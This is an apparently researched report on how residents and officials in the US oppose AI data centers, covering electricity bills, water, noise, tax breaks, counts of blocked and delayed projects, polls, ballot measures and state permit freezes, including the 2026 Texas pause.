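# Local opposition to AI data centers and its effect on the growth of computing power

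## What residents object to and how they can stop a data center

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and their power and cooling equipment. AI companies train and run their models in the largest ones, and "compute" means the computing power available for this. Data centers used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that their share will reach 11.8% in 2030, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

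Across the United States, residents and local officials are fighting new data centers over electricity bills, water, noise and tax breaks. Some observers argue that this opposition is slowing the growth of computing power, and with it the progress of AI. In 2025, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* made this argument widely known. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, cautions that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape".

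The argument strings together five claims:

1. Residents object to a data center.
2. Officials respond by refusing or delaying a permit.
3. The developer loses the project or finishes it late, and nobody builds the same capacity elsewhere.
4. Total compute falls below what it would have been.
5. AI progress slows.

A crowded town hall shows that residents object to a data center, but not that they will stop it or that stopping it would reduce the country's computing power. In May 2024 the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, after residents pressed officials not to rezone the land. That August, Tract announced a similar project in the Buckeye area, this time with the mayor's support. The residents stopped the first project, but it's doubtful that the country lost any computing power as a result.

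### What a large AI data center needs

Engineers describe the size of a data center by the power it can draw. The largest AI campuses now reach a gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) or more. Before a data center can run, its developer needs land, power, cooling, chips and a customer. The customer is often a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft) or an AI company such as OpenAI. Developers can announce a project long before they have all of this, so "announced capacity" may include sites that lack permits, electricity or a customer.

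Access to power strongly influences where developers build data centers. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) points out that a new site can wait years to join the grid, so developers favor places that will connect them quickly. They also want fiber-optic lines and a city nearby. Counties with data centers have slightly higher electricity rates than counties without them, so cheap electricity matters less than one might expect.

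Local residents have a good deal of influence over a data center's land, power lines and water, but little over its chips or customers. *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026) quotes a developer who told the Associated Press that "you could have power to a site and it's futile" if the site doesn't get zoning approval.

### One project, from farmland to construction

Saline Township is a farming community of about 2,200 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan. The developer Related Digital is building a campus there for Oracle and OpenAI, and the project has passed through every stage where opponents might have stopped it.

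**Land.** A developer buys land, or an option on it, by private contract, and no public body votes on the sale. In Saline the site was 575 acres of farmland. Neighbors often learn of a project late, so the first thing they can do is request public records. In Hermantown, Minnesota, an environmental group used such a request to show that state, county, city and utility officials had known about a proposed campus for a year. "The secrecy just drives people crazy," a man who lives across the road told Levy.

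**Rezoning.** Most large sites need the local government to change the permitted use of the land. An elected board usually decides after public hearings, and residents have the most power at this stage. In September 2025 the Saline board voted 4–1 against rezoning. Two days later the developer and the landowners sued (Inside Climate News, *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*). They relied on Michigan's ban on "exclusionary zoning", which prevents a local government from totally excluding a lawful and viable land use if suitable land exists and there is a demonstrated need (Michigan Public, 2026).

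The township settled about five weeks after its refusal. According to Planet Detroit (2025), the October 15 deal included $4 million for farmland preservation, $2 million for a community fund and $8 million for fire services. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the developer also accepted a noise limit and agreed not to expand the site. Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards away, then asked the court to undo the settlement, alleging that the township had agreed to it in secret. A judge refused to let her join the case, according to WXYZ, a Detroit television station.

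A lopsided vote against a project can have little effect where state law favors the developer, though in other cases it can stop the project for good. When residents of Peculiar, Missouri, fought a $1.5 billion proposal, the city removed data centers from its zoning code.

**Interconnection** is the study, agreement and equipment that connect a large user to the grid. The utility negotiates the terms, and in Michigan the state's Public Service Commission reviews the contract. DTE Energy agreed to supply the Saline campus with 1.4 GW, Gander Newsroom (2025) reported. In a year at full power, the campus would use about 6% as much electricity as all US data centers used in 2024. Opponents protested, and the commission held an online public hearing before approving the contract. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, continues to contest it. She argues that DTE redacted the contracts so heavily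 that they don't prove its claim that other customers will pay nothing extra, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026).

In some places, opponents object to the power equipment a data center needs. The board of Fairfax County, Virginia, gave one project initial approval in September 2024. The project's opponents then shifted their objections to the substation and transmission lines that the utility would have to build near homes.

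**Air and water permits.** State or local environmental regulators generally decide whether a site may run its generators, and the local water utility decides whether it can supply the cooling system. Some developers build on-site power, usually gas-fired, to depend less on the grid, but this gives opponents another permit to challenge. In Memphis, Tennessee, residents feared that turbines at a data center owned by Elon Musk's company xAI would worsen air quality. A community group began monitoring pollution itself and the NAACP sued, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Water utilities can also refuse service, as one regional authority in Michigan has done with proposed data centers since the Saline settlement, Tom's Hardware reported.

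**Construction.** Once construction begins, opponents' remaining options are mostly political. By April 2026 the companies in Saline said major construction was well under way. In July the township board granted a much smaller tax break than a company behind the project had proposed. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, went further and recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data center, which the new board canceled the next month. In King George County, Virginia, a newly elected board voted to renegotiate an agreement with Amazon that the previous board had approved months earlier.

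### Electricity bills

A household's bill covers electricity and the wires that carry it. In many regions it also covers "capacity", a payment to power plants for being available when demand peaks. The complaint that data centers raise bills is strongest for capacity.

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. It buys capacity in advance at auctions, based on forecast demand. If the forecast jumps and new power plants can't be built in time, the price rises for everyone. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent monitor, attributes $29.4 billion, or 46.2%, of the charges from the last four auctions to data centers (*Market Monitor Report*, 2026). Utility Dive reported that unbuilt data centers accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion data center cost in the December 2025 auction. Households can therefore end up paying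 for a data center that local opposition later blocks.

Capacity is a fairly small part of the cost of power, though. In the first half of 2026, wholesale electricity in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, and the monitor traced $11.11 of that to data centers' effect on capacity prices. The total had risen by $38.34 in a year, mostly because energy itself cost more. The $11.11 excludes data centers' effect on energy prices, so their full share is probably larger. Kay and colleagues modeled that effect for the whole country and found that existing data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average, and that new ones could raise them by 20% to 50% by 2028.

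Two studies of what households actually paid, however, did not find that data centers raised bills. Researchers at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities help fund, estimated in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%, probably because a big new customer helps pay the grid's large fixed costs. A team at the Rutgers Bloustein School compared bills across utility territories and found no statistically significant effect. The team's two main estimates were an increase of $0.35 a month and a decrease of $2.00.

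These results conflict less than they seem to, because the institute's data run from 2015 to 2024, before the expensive PJM auctions affected customers' bills. Its researchers also warn that a supply shortage could reverse the effect. JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, likewise found that data centers there pay their full cost of service now, but that their growth will likely raise costs for others.

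Who pays in future depends on rules that regulators can change. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of building all 38.9 GW of data centers announced for Texas by 2030. In the main case, households paid an extra 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in summer, or about $16 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices made up 68% of the increase and transmission charges the rest. Letting developers put gas plants beside the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents. Exempting data centers from the shared cost of transmission raised it to 1.87 cents.

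E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don't do — to electricity prices* discusses technology companies' pledge not to pass the cost of their infrastructure on to the public. Even under this pledge, a company could pay for every new wire and still push up the wholesale price. PJM's monitor has proposed a more direct remedy, a separate auction in which data centers buy their own capacity.

Few developers will build everything they announce, so the Texas figure is better read as a high estimate. But the increase doesn't shrink in proportion to the load. With a quarter of the announced load, the wholesale part of the increase was 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents with all of it.

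### Water

Residents' complaints about water look weak against national totals. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centers will account for 0.6% to 1.1% of the water that US public systems withdraw in 2030, if they keep using it at the 2024 rate. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, puts data centers' share of US water consumption at under 1%, even including the water used by the power plants that supply them (*The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble*, 2026). Estimates of that indirect use differ mainly because some include hydroelectric dams and others don't.

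However, a town can't draw on the national water supply. Data centers mostly buy treated water from the local utility, and those with evaporative cooling need the most on the hottest days. Han and colleagues found that a site's peak daily use is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten times. The utility has to build enough pipes and treatment plants to meet that peak. By 2030, data centers are projected to need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity, compared with New York City's average supply of about 1,000 million.

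In Newton County, Georgia, a company proposing a data center asked for 6 million gallons of water a day, and a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". Paying for upgrades can fix some of these shortages. A Wisconsin town with less than 2 million gallons a day to spare received a request for 1.2 million, and the developer paid more than $100 million for upgrades. Adding capacity can also take years, and one expansion in Indiana will need about six.

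The complaint about water is therefore well founded at some sites and has almost no basis at others. Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group, found withdrawals ranging from 270 to 3.9 million gallons a day. A developer can also choose dry cooling, which uses no water but more electricity, so a town that succeeds in reducing water use may worsen the strain on the grid. One technology company says that evaporative cooling, which uses water, will cut power demand at its Louisiana campuses by 25% to 35% during summer peaks.

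### Noise

Of the four complaints, noise has the weakest evidence. The sound comes from fans and chillers, which run day and night, and from diesel generators. Neighbors have reported headaches, vertigo, lost sleep and high blood pressure, according to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI), but these reports don't establish that the noise caused the problems.

Noise measurements tend to support the industry's position. Broadband Breakfast reported that JLARC put typical levels at 40 to 59 decibels, between a library and a conversation at three feet. Nelson Acoustical (2025) took readings that May for Prince William County, Virginia, where residents had complained for years, and could not separate the data centers' sound from the traffic. Low-frequency noise stayed within the limits the firm applied, and the noise that exceeded the limits at night appeared to come from the road.

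A decibel reading may miss what bothers people, though. Kyle Hart of the National Parks Conservation Association told EESI that meters capture low-frequency sound poorly, which makes local noise limits hard to enforce. The usefulness of a limit like the one in the Saline settlement therefore depends on how compliance is checked. Nelson Acoustical accepted that neighbors can pick out the hum better than a visitor can, and that louder noise in the past may have left them more sensitive to it. In Sterling, Virginia, a resident sent the operator Vantage a video and sound readings from a phone, and the company replied that its team had seen no "abnormalities" that day, according to E&E News' *One obstacle for Trump's AI power pledge*.

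### Tax breaks

States compete for data centers by waiving taxes, commonly the sales tax on equipment. Opponents say the public gives up revenue for a building that employs few people once it opens. In a 2025 study cited by Kay and colleagues, the economists Gargano and Giacoletti found that state incentives change where companies build but don't bring a matching rise in local technology jobs.

A township with a tiny budget can gain a lot from a data center even while the state treasury loses money. Related Digital estimated that its campus would quadruple Saline Township's property tax revenue, from about $754,000 a year to roughly $3 million, according to Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed*. The project's backers also expect more than 2,500 construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones. These are the promoters' own figures, from before the township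 granted its tax break, but they could still be accurate.

Offers like this don't reliably win consent. In Matthews, North Carolina, a data center would have funded half the city's budget, but Mayor John Higdon described the messages from residents as "999 to one against". He told the developers they would lose the vote unanimously, and they withdrew the proposal before it took place.

### Opposition across party lines

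Roughly 70% of Americans oppose having a data center near them, according to a survey cited by researchers at the Electric Power Research Institute. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* that 90% of comments at hundreds of local government meetings were negative. People who speak at these meetings rarely represent the whole town, so the survey is a better measure of general opinion, but the comments are what officials hear before they vote.

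Politicians from both parties oppose data centers. Data Center Watch reviewed the statements of elected officials in districts with large proposals and found that 55% of those who publicly opposed the projects were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. Large projects tend to be in Republican states, so the split doesn't show that Republicans are more hostile. Republican officials more often object to tax incentives and strain on the grid, while Democrats talk more about the environment and the use of resources. In North Carolina, a heavily Republican county has stalled a 1,845-acre project despite its promised tax revenue (Skibell, 2026, *The data center boom — and its tax promises — run into rural resistance*).

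Some opposition has little to do with the particular site. Brookings describes residents who worry that AI will take jobs and that large technology companies have too much power. A developer can't resolve those objections by changing the facility, such as by installing quieter fans or a bigger water main.

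## Counts of blocked and delayed projects

The $64 billion figure in Data Center Watch's 2025 report is the combined announced value of 13 projects, two of which account for 60% of the total. Data Center Watch published the full list, including three more projects with no disclosed value, so anyone can check the sum and look up what later happened to each project.

### How Data Center Watch compiled its list

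10a Labs runs Data Center Watch as a consulting business that helps clients "identify and evaluate political risks to large data center projects".

The 2025 report covered the 28 states where American hyperscalers were planning or developing data centers larger than 50 megawatts. Between May 2024 and March 2025, its researchers searched local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements for disputes from the previous two years. They used both large language models and human analysts, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025).

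Researchers found 142 opposition groups in 24 states, 42 of them in Virginia. The count includes both neighbors who organize on social media and local chapters of the Sierra Club. It also includes groups that campaign against a power plant or for a new tax on data centers, so not all 142 were trying to stop a particular data center.

Data Center Watch counts a project as "blocked" if the authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. A project counts as "delayed" if something has disrupted its timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. If a developer revives a blocked project, the project moves to the delayed list. If the developer instead proposes something similar nearby, the original stays on the blocked list and the new proposal counts as a separate project.

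Data Center Watch listed power availability and market conditions, along with opposition, among the causes of delay. Exponent added that permitting procedures or regulatory changes had caused many of the delays. That point is fair but hard to apply, because opponents often work through those same procedures. Exponent also wrote that local groups had not opposed several of the large projects on the blocked list, but the list describes local objections to all six. Exponent seems to have mistaken the rule about nearby proposals for a description of particular cases.

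### The blocked projects

The six blocked projects add up to $17.8 billion, and Tract's proposal in Arizona makes up $14 billion of that. The other five, two in Virginia and one each in Missouri, Indiana and Oregon, add up to $3.8 billion.

Tract applied to rezone about 1,000 acres for as many as 30 buildings. Staff in Goodyear and Buckeye objected that the plan didn't fit the intended use of the land, according to ABC15's *$14 billion West Valley data center project request withdrawn*. Tract withdrew the plan in May 2024 and replaced it with a larger one. Buckeye's council unanimously approved an agreement for a $20 billion campus on August 6, ABC15 reported. Tract (2024) said the new site could hold up to 40 data centers and draw up to 1.8 GW.

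Tract was pursuing both sites at once, so the second was not simply a relocation of the first project. Tract described its purchase of the second site as the result of 24 months of work, which must have begun well before it withdrew the first plan. Buckeye's planning commission had recommended the zoning change for the second site in February, DatacenterDynamics reported. Without the opposition, Tract might have developed both sites.

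Tract prepares land for other companies to use, so it needs customers and electricity as well as zoning. Losing the smaller site reduced the country's computing power if land was the limit, but may have had no effect if customers or electricity were scarce. The $14 billion is therefore a poor measure of lost computing power, and $3.8 billion is a more cautious figure for what opponents had blocked by March 2025.

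Even the $3.8 billion includes a project that returned in smaller form. DC Blox withdrew a $500 million proposal near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024 and announced a new one for the same site three months later. The new plan had two thirds less floor area and put the building on a part of the site that didn't need rezoning. Data Center Watch lists the project as blocked, but under its own rule this looks like a revived project, which should be listed as delayed.

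Moving a project to another town doesn't always work. Provident Realty Advisors gave up on a $1.3 billion project in Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024. It also met strong opposition in nearby Burns Harbor that summer and withdrew its petition there in October. As of March 2025, it had not submitted a new version.

### The delayed projects and the Digital Gateway

Seven of the ten delayed projects have a reported value, and together they total $46.7 billion. All but about $0.8 billion of this was in Virginia, so the 2025 report is weak evidence that expensive projects were being delayed across the country at that time.

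The Digital Gateway in Prince William County accounted for $24.7 billion, more than half of the delayed sum. Two developers, QTS and Compass Datacenters, planned 22 million square feet of data centers beside Manassas National Battlefield Park. The county board approved the rezonings in December 2023, after a public hearing of about 27 hours. A homeowners' association, the American Battlefield Trust and local residents sued.

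When Data Center Watch published its report, opponents of the Digital Gateway project seemed to be losing, since a judge had dismissed one of their lawsuits in October 2024. In August 2025 a county judge voided the project's rezonings, and Virginia's Court of Appeals unanimously upheld that decision on March 31, 2026. The county board and Compass dropped out, and QTS ended the project on July 2 by withdrawing its last appeal, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026).

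The appeals court ruled that the county had not given the public proper notice before approving the rezonings. It didn't rule on noise, power lines or the battlefield. Still, it's reasonable to credit the opponents with stopping the project, because the rezonings would have stood if nobody had sued. All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026) notes that the court left the county's land-use plan in place. Another developer could therefore apply to rezone the same land.

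Adding the Digital Gateway to the blocked list raises the blocked total from $17.8 billion to $42.5 billion, or to $28.5 billion if Tract's $14 billion is excluded. A delay is not in itself a loss, but this project, the largest of those counted as delayed in 2025, was later blocked.

Other "delayed" projects were in much better shape. By March 2025, three of them had already won the votes they had been waiting for:

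- Powhatan County, Virginia, approved a $3 billion campus by 3–2 in October 2024. It still needed a substation and power lines.
- Fort Worth, Texas, approved the zoning for a $750 million campus, which still needed approval of its site plan.
- Santa Clara, California, approved a data center on appeal. The dispute had cost the developer five months.

A $12 billion proposal in Culpeper County, Virginia, was at the other extreme. The planning commission voted against it unanimously in June 2024, and the developer asked the county board to put off its decision. The project was inactive nine months later. Data Center Watch put it in the same category as the Santa Clara project.

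### Later counts

Data Center Watch's later totals are much larger:

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Opposition groups found by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | at least 48 | at least $156 billion | 396 |
| First quarter of 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | 833 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

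The total for all of 2025 includes the second quarter. It comes from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update*, which also gives a slightly lower figure of $152 billion. Fortune (2026) reported the number of projects for that year.

Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* reports that the projects blocked or delayed in that quarter were worth more than all earlier ones tracked since 2023. If the $98 billion figure for the quarter still stands, the other nine months of 2025 added only about $58 billion. Data Center Watch called the second half of the year a turning point, which may be true of the politics but isn't reflected in the announced project values.

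Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* describes an "unprecedented surge", and the number of projects did jump, but their average value fell from $4.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. These averages are rough because some projects have no disclosed value. The drop could mean that opponents had begun to fight smaller data centers, or that Data Center Watch had begun to notice more of them. The 2025 report covered 28 states, while the groups found by early 2026 were spread over 49. This wider search probably explains some of the increase in projects, but the published figures don't show how much.

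TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported that the number of blocked and delayed projects fell by 40% in the second quarter of 2026, and their value by almost half. The number of opposition groups barely changed, so residents had not necessarily lost interest. Developers may have become better at winning consent or started avoiding hostile towns. Either would lower the count, but only the first would mean that opposition was holding back construction less. One quarter of data is also weak evidence of a trend.

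Data Center Watch announced the second-quarter report in September 2026. The newest count, for the third quarter, comes from another tracker, Relae, which found that community opposition had stopped 16 projects, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025 (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and ended four more by banning data centers through zoning. Developers withdrew the other five.

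Relae put the value of these projects at $64 billion. This matches Data Center Watch's famous total only by coincidence. Relae's figure covers cancellations in a single quarter, whereas Data Center Watch's covered two years and consisted mostly of delays. The fairer comparison is with the $17.8 billion that Data Center Watch originally listed as blocked, and on that basis opponents are stopping far more than they used to. (A longer-run total in Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, is $271 million withdrawn or stalled since 2024. That can't be right if a single quarter came to $64 billion, and probably should be $271 billion.)

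Other cancellation counts are consistent with this. Fortune reported six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. Together with Relae's count of 16 for the third quarter, these figures suggest that cancellations rose steeply until early 2026 and then stayed high without clearly rising further. However, the trackers may use different definitions, so the apparent leveling off may not be real.

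The increase has been uneven across the country. Gizmodo reported that local opposition canceled no projects in Texas in 2025, so developers refused elsewhere could still look to one of the largest markets. But in 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit and a statewide pause on grid connections, according to Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*.

### From disputed dollars to lost computing power

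The dollar totals add up the announced values of projects, and most of this money was never close to being spent. Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data center operators, found that protests typically lead to cancellations at a very early stage, while developers are still acquiring land or seeking zoning. In the 2026 cases it listed, no one had yet invested in physical infrastructure. Canceled projects may also have had little chance of being built, and the research firm SemiAnalysis argues that most were speculative.

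The dollar values aren't consistent either. Data Center Watch listed the Santa Clara project at $79 million, which is what the developer paid for the property, not the cost of a data center. Industrial Info Resources, which tracks industrial construction, listed 112 canceled or delayed US data centers that were due to start construction between 2025 and 2027. Egan reported that they were worth about $58 billion. That list has more than twice as many projects as Data Center Watch counted for 2025, but their total value is little more than a third as large. The two lists cover different periods and may include projects stopped or delayed for different reasons, but a gap this wide is a good reason to distrust any single dollar figure.

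The dollar totals can be roughly converted into power capacity using the Powhatan campus, the first DC Blox plan and Tract's second site, whose prices and capacities are both known, at $10 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the original $64 billion represents about 6 GW. The $130 billion from the first quarter of 2026 would be 12 or 13 GW, or less if some of the announced values include chips. For comparison, US developers planned to complete 16 GW during 2026, according to the research firm Sightline Climate, cited in Hiar (2026), *Data center construction delays grow*. The disputed projects are therefore large enough to affect the growth of computing power if most of them never get built and nothing replaces them.

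Many delayed projects will still get built, and the totals count a one-month delay the same as a five-year delay. Saline Township's refusal of a project that Fortune valued at $16 billion lasted only about five weeks, but that is long enough for the project to count as "delayed" under Data Center Watch's definitions. A more useful total would multiply each project's capacity by the length of its delay.

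It's also hard to know how these projects would have fared without opposition. Data Center Watch reported that 20 of the 30 protested projects it tracked in the second quarter of 2025 (66%) were blocked or delayed. That rate excludes projects that went ahead without protest. In the second quarter of 2026, disrupted projects amounted to more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. This figure may be closer to a national rate, but it could still be too high because a firm that looks for political risk is likely to find contested projects first.

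Uncontested projects also run late. Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the data centers due in 2026 to be delayed, citing limited power and shortages of grid equipment as well as local opposition. If a project would have waited two years for a transformer anyway, a one-year zoning fight may not delay it further. To isolate the effect of opposition, researchers would have to compare contested projects with similar uncontested ones. None of the trackers has published such a comparison.

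The counts may understate the effect of local opposition. Trackers that rely on news reports and public filings miss sites that developers drop before announcing them, as well as projects that companies never propose because a county looks hostile. Independence County, Arkansas, for example, adopted a moratorium through 2031 without having a specific proposal in front of it, and any developer it deters won't appear in the totals. The dollar figures also leave out projects with undisclosed values, however large they are.

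The totals are too high in some ways and too low in others, and there's no reason to think the errors cancel out. These counts are also harder to check now. 10a Labs released the project list in its first report for free, which let readers find the list's weak points, but it sells the detailed versions of later reports and priced Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* at $2,500. The free summary for early 2026 doesn't identify the 75 projects, so readers can't tell how many resemble the Digital Gateway and how many resemble Santa Clara. 10a Labs also advises clients on political risk, so it benefits when the risk looks large, though this doesn't make its numbers wrong.

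## Votes, moratoriums and the policy response

Polls and elections measure opposition without relying on lists of disputed projects. They also affect what developers can build, because officials who fear losing their seats may refuse permits they would once have granted.

### Public opinion

Opposition to nearby data centers grew quickly in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that in a June and July survey of 1,320 US adult citizens, 61% said they would oppose new data centers in their area, up from 49% in February and March. In the later survey, 14% said they would support them and 25% chose neither.

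*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a March Gallup poll in which 71% opposed a data center "in your area to support artificial intelligence". Opposition was 22 points lower in Annenberg's poll at about the same time, probably because Annenberg offered a neutral answer and Gallup's four choices did not. The rise within Annenberg's series is therefore more informative than the level in either poll.

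Support for data centers in general has fallen too. According to Change Research (2026), 65% of voters supported building them across the United States in March 2025 and 14% were opposed. By April 2026, about 36% were in favor and 53% were opposed. Since about half of voters now oppose data centers even elsewhere in the country, local opposition can't come only from people who would accept one somewhere else. Opinion could still change a good deal, because many Americans are unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*).

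### Elections and ballot measures

Early votes in two small towns showed that officials could lose their seats over a single data center project. Voters in Cascade Locks recalled two port officials in 2023, and in 2024 voters in Warrenton, Virginia, replaced council members who had supported an Amazon data center.

Local votes on data centers spread in 2026. By November 4, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers, and 46 of the results favored tighter control, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Voters in ten states decided 41 of the measures on November 3, the day of the midterm elections.

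*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved five full bans and 12 partial bans in November. Some of the partial bans apply only to large data centers. Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums (temporary legal halts), and Wilmington, Ohio, refused to rezone four areas of land. Nine of the 40 restrictive results, including all seven in Illinois, were advisory and are not legally binding.

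These towns are not a random sample. Of the 38 measures Ballotpedia had counted by September, 31 had qualified through citizen petitions, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), and a petition reaches the ballot only where enough people already care about the issue to collect signatures. The measures were also concentrated in Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 on the November ballot, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

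The 46 results are therefore weak evidence of how a typical county would vote. Still, the polls suggest that many other places would vote the same way. In Ohio, a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% favored a temporary ban on new construction. But opponents there who proposed a statewide constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July. They now hope to put it to voters in November 2027.

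Developers may not be able to rely on a council's approval where residents can force a referendum. Some towns now require a public vote on large projects. Grove City, Ohio, requires one for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

It's harder to tell how much data centers affected the congressional elections. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). A Newsweek analysis found that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose than those who opposed them (cited in Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). But Democrats won the House by a landslide, so many of the losing Republicans might have lost regardless of their position on data centers.

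### From local pauses to state restrictions

At least 100 localities had approved data center moratoriums by late July 2026, according to Brookings. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that most states had at least one by early August. Officials mostly intended the moratoriums as pauses while they wrote development standards.

The pauses vary a lot in what they stop and how long they last. Boise, Idaho, adopted one on November 10 when it had no pending applications for a "mega data center", so the pause can deter projects but hasn't interrupted any. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended a moratorium that prevents the city from accepting rezoning and building-permit applications until the end of June 2027. The Memphis council rejected an 18-month pause in a 6–6 vote, then passed a 135-day pause 7–5.

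Writing the new rules can take longer than officials expect. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month moratorium in August. In November its council debated draft zoning rules for more than three hours and sent part of them back to the planning commission.

A freeze on state permits keeps a developer turned away by one town from trying another in the same state. Maine's legislature was the first to pass such a freeze, LD 307, which would have barred permits until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it didn't exempt one project with strong community support. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported that communities elsewhere turned to ballot measures after the veto.

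In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to one year on state environmental permits for data centers using at least 50 megawatts, while the environmental agency considers new rules. Oregon had already frozen the use of state land for data centers, and on October 9 it also stopped issuing them air and water-discharge permits through July 1, 2027, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). Georgia may be next, since Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governorship after campaigning for a statewide pause.

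These orders withhold permits, so a developer that already has all its approvals can generally keep building. A state freeze is therefore much less drastic in its first months than it sounds, but it becomes more serious the longer it lasts.

### The Texas freeze

Texas is the most important test of state restrictions because about a quarter of planned US AI infrastructure is due to go there, according to a CNN estimate cited by Bickerton. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed the state's 20-year sales tax exemption for large data centers in 2015 and was still calling Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025. By June 2026, with rural communities objecting and an election approaching, he wanted to end the exemption.

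On August 3, 2026, Abbott halted new data center connections to the state's electricity grid and ordered its operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to audit the projects waiting to connect. Developers had to provide information on their power and water use, ownership, tax breaks and effects on nearby communities. ERCOT was then tracking more than 400 GW of data center projects (Kearney and Crooks, 2026, *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*). That is far more than developers are likely to build, so there was a reasonable case for checking which projects were real.

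Developers could still avoid the grid by generating power on site. Abbott largely blocked that option on September 21, when he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audits were complete. Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* that Abbott said the agency would need the audits' findings to judge future applications.

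Texas still processed some data center permits after Governor Abbott ordered a pause. Two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order, Baddour (2026) reported in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*. At least six were new stormwater permits, which developers need before they clear and grade large sites, Foxhall (2026) reported in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) said it was complying with the order. Mesa reported that some permits had cleared the agency's automated filing system, and that the agency responded by suspending 17 construction approvals and requiring paper applications.

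Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned for a stricter moratorium. Ten days later, his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and by November 16 the agency was issuing permits again. One of the first permits was for a gas plant of about 750 megawatts for SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data center in the Rio Grande Valley.

The environmental freeze lasted eight weeks. As of November 5, ERCOT had answers from 433 of 465 projects, and it plans to publish its findings on December 10. Abbott had said the pause was needed to consider those findings, so it's odd that permits resumed before anyone outside the state government could read them. Hinojosa had predicted during the campaign that Abbott would lift the freeze right after the election.

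Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027. She has promised a moratorium on "any new permits" until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. These would:

- make developers prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water;
- end subsidies and ban nondisclosure agreements;
- require union labor;
- make a water contract unenforceable if it threatens a community's supply;
- give communities a say in where data centers go.

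As governor, she can replace Abbott's directives and choose who chairs TCEQ and the utility commission, but new commissioners need the state senate's approval. The legislature's regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, and bills it passes generally won't take effect until September 1. A moratorium that began on her first day would last more than four months if she lifted it at the end of the session, or more than seven if she waited for the laws to take effect. It could be shorter if she reached a deal with developers.

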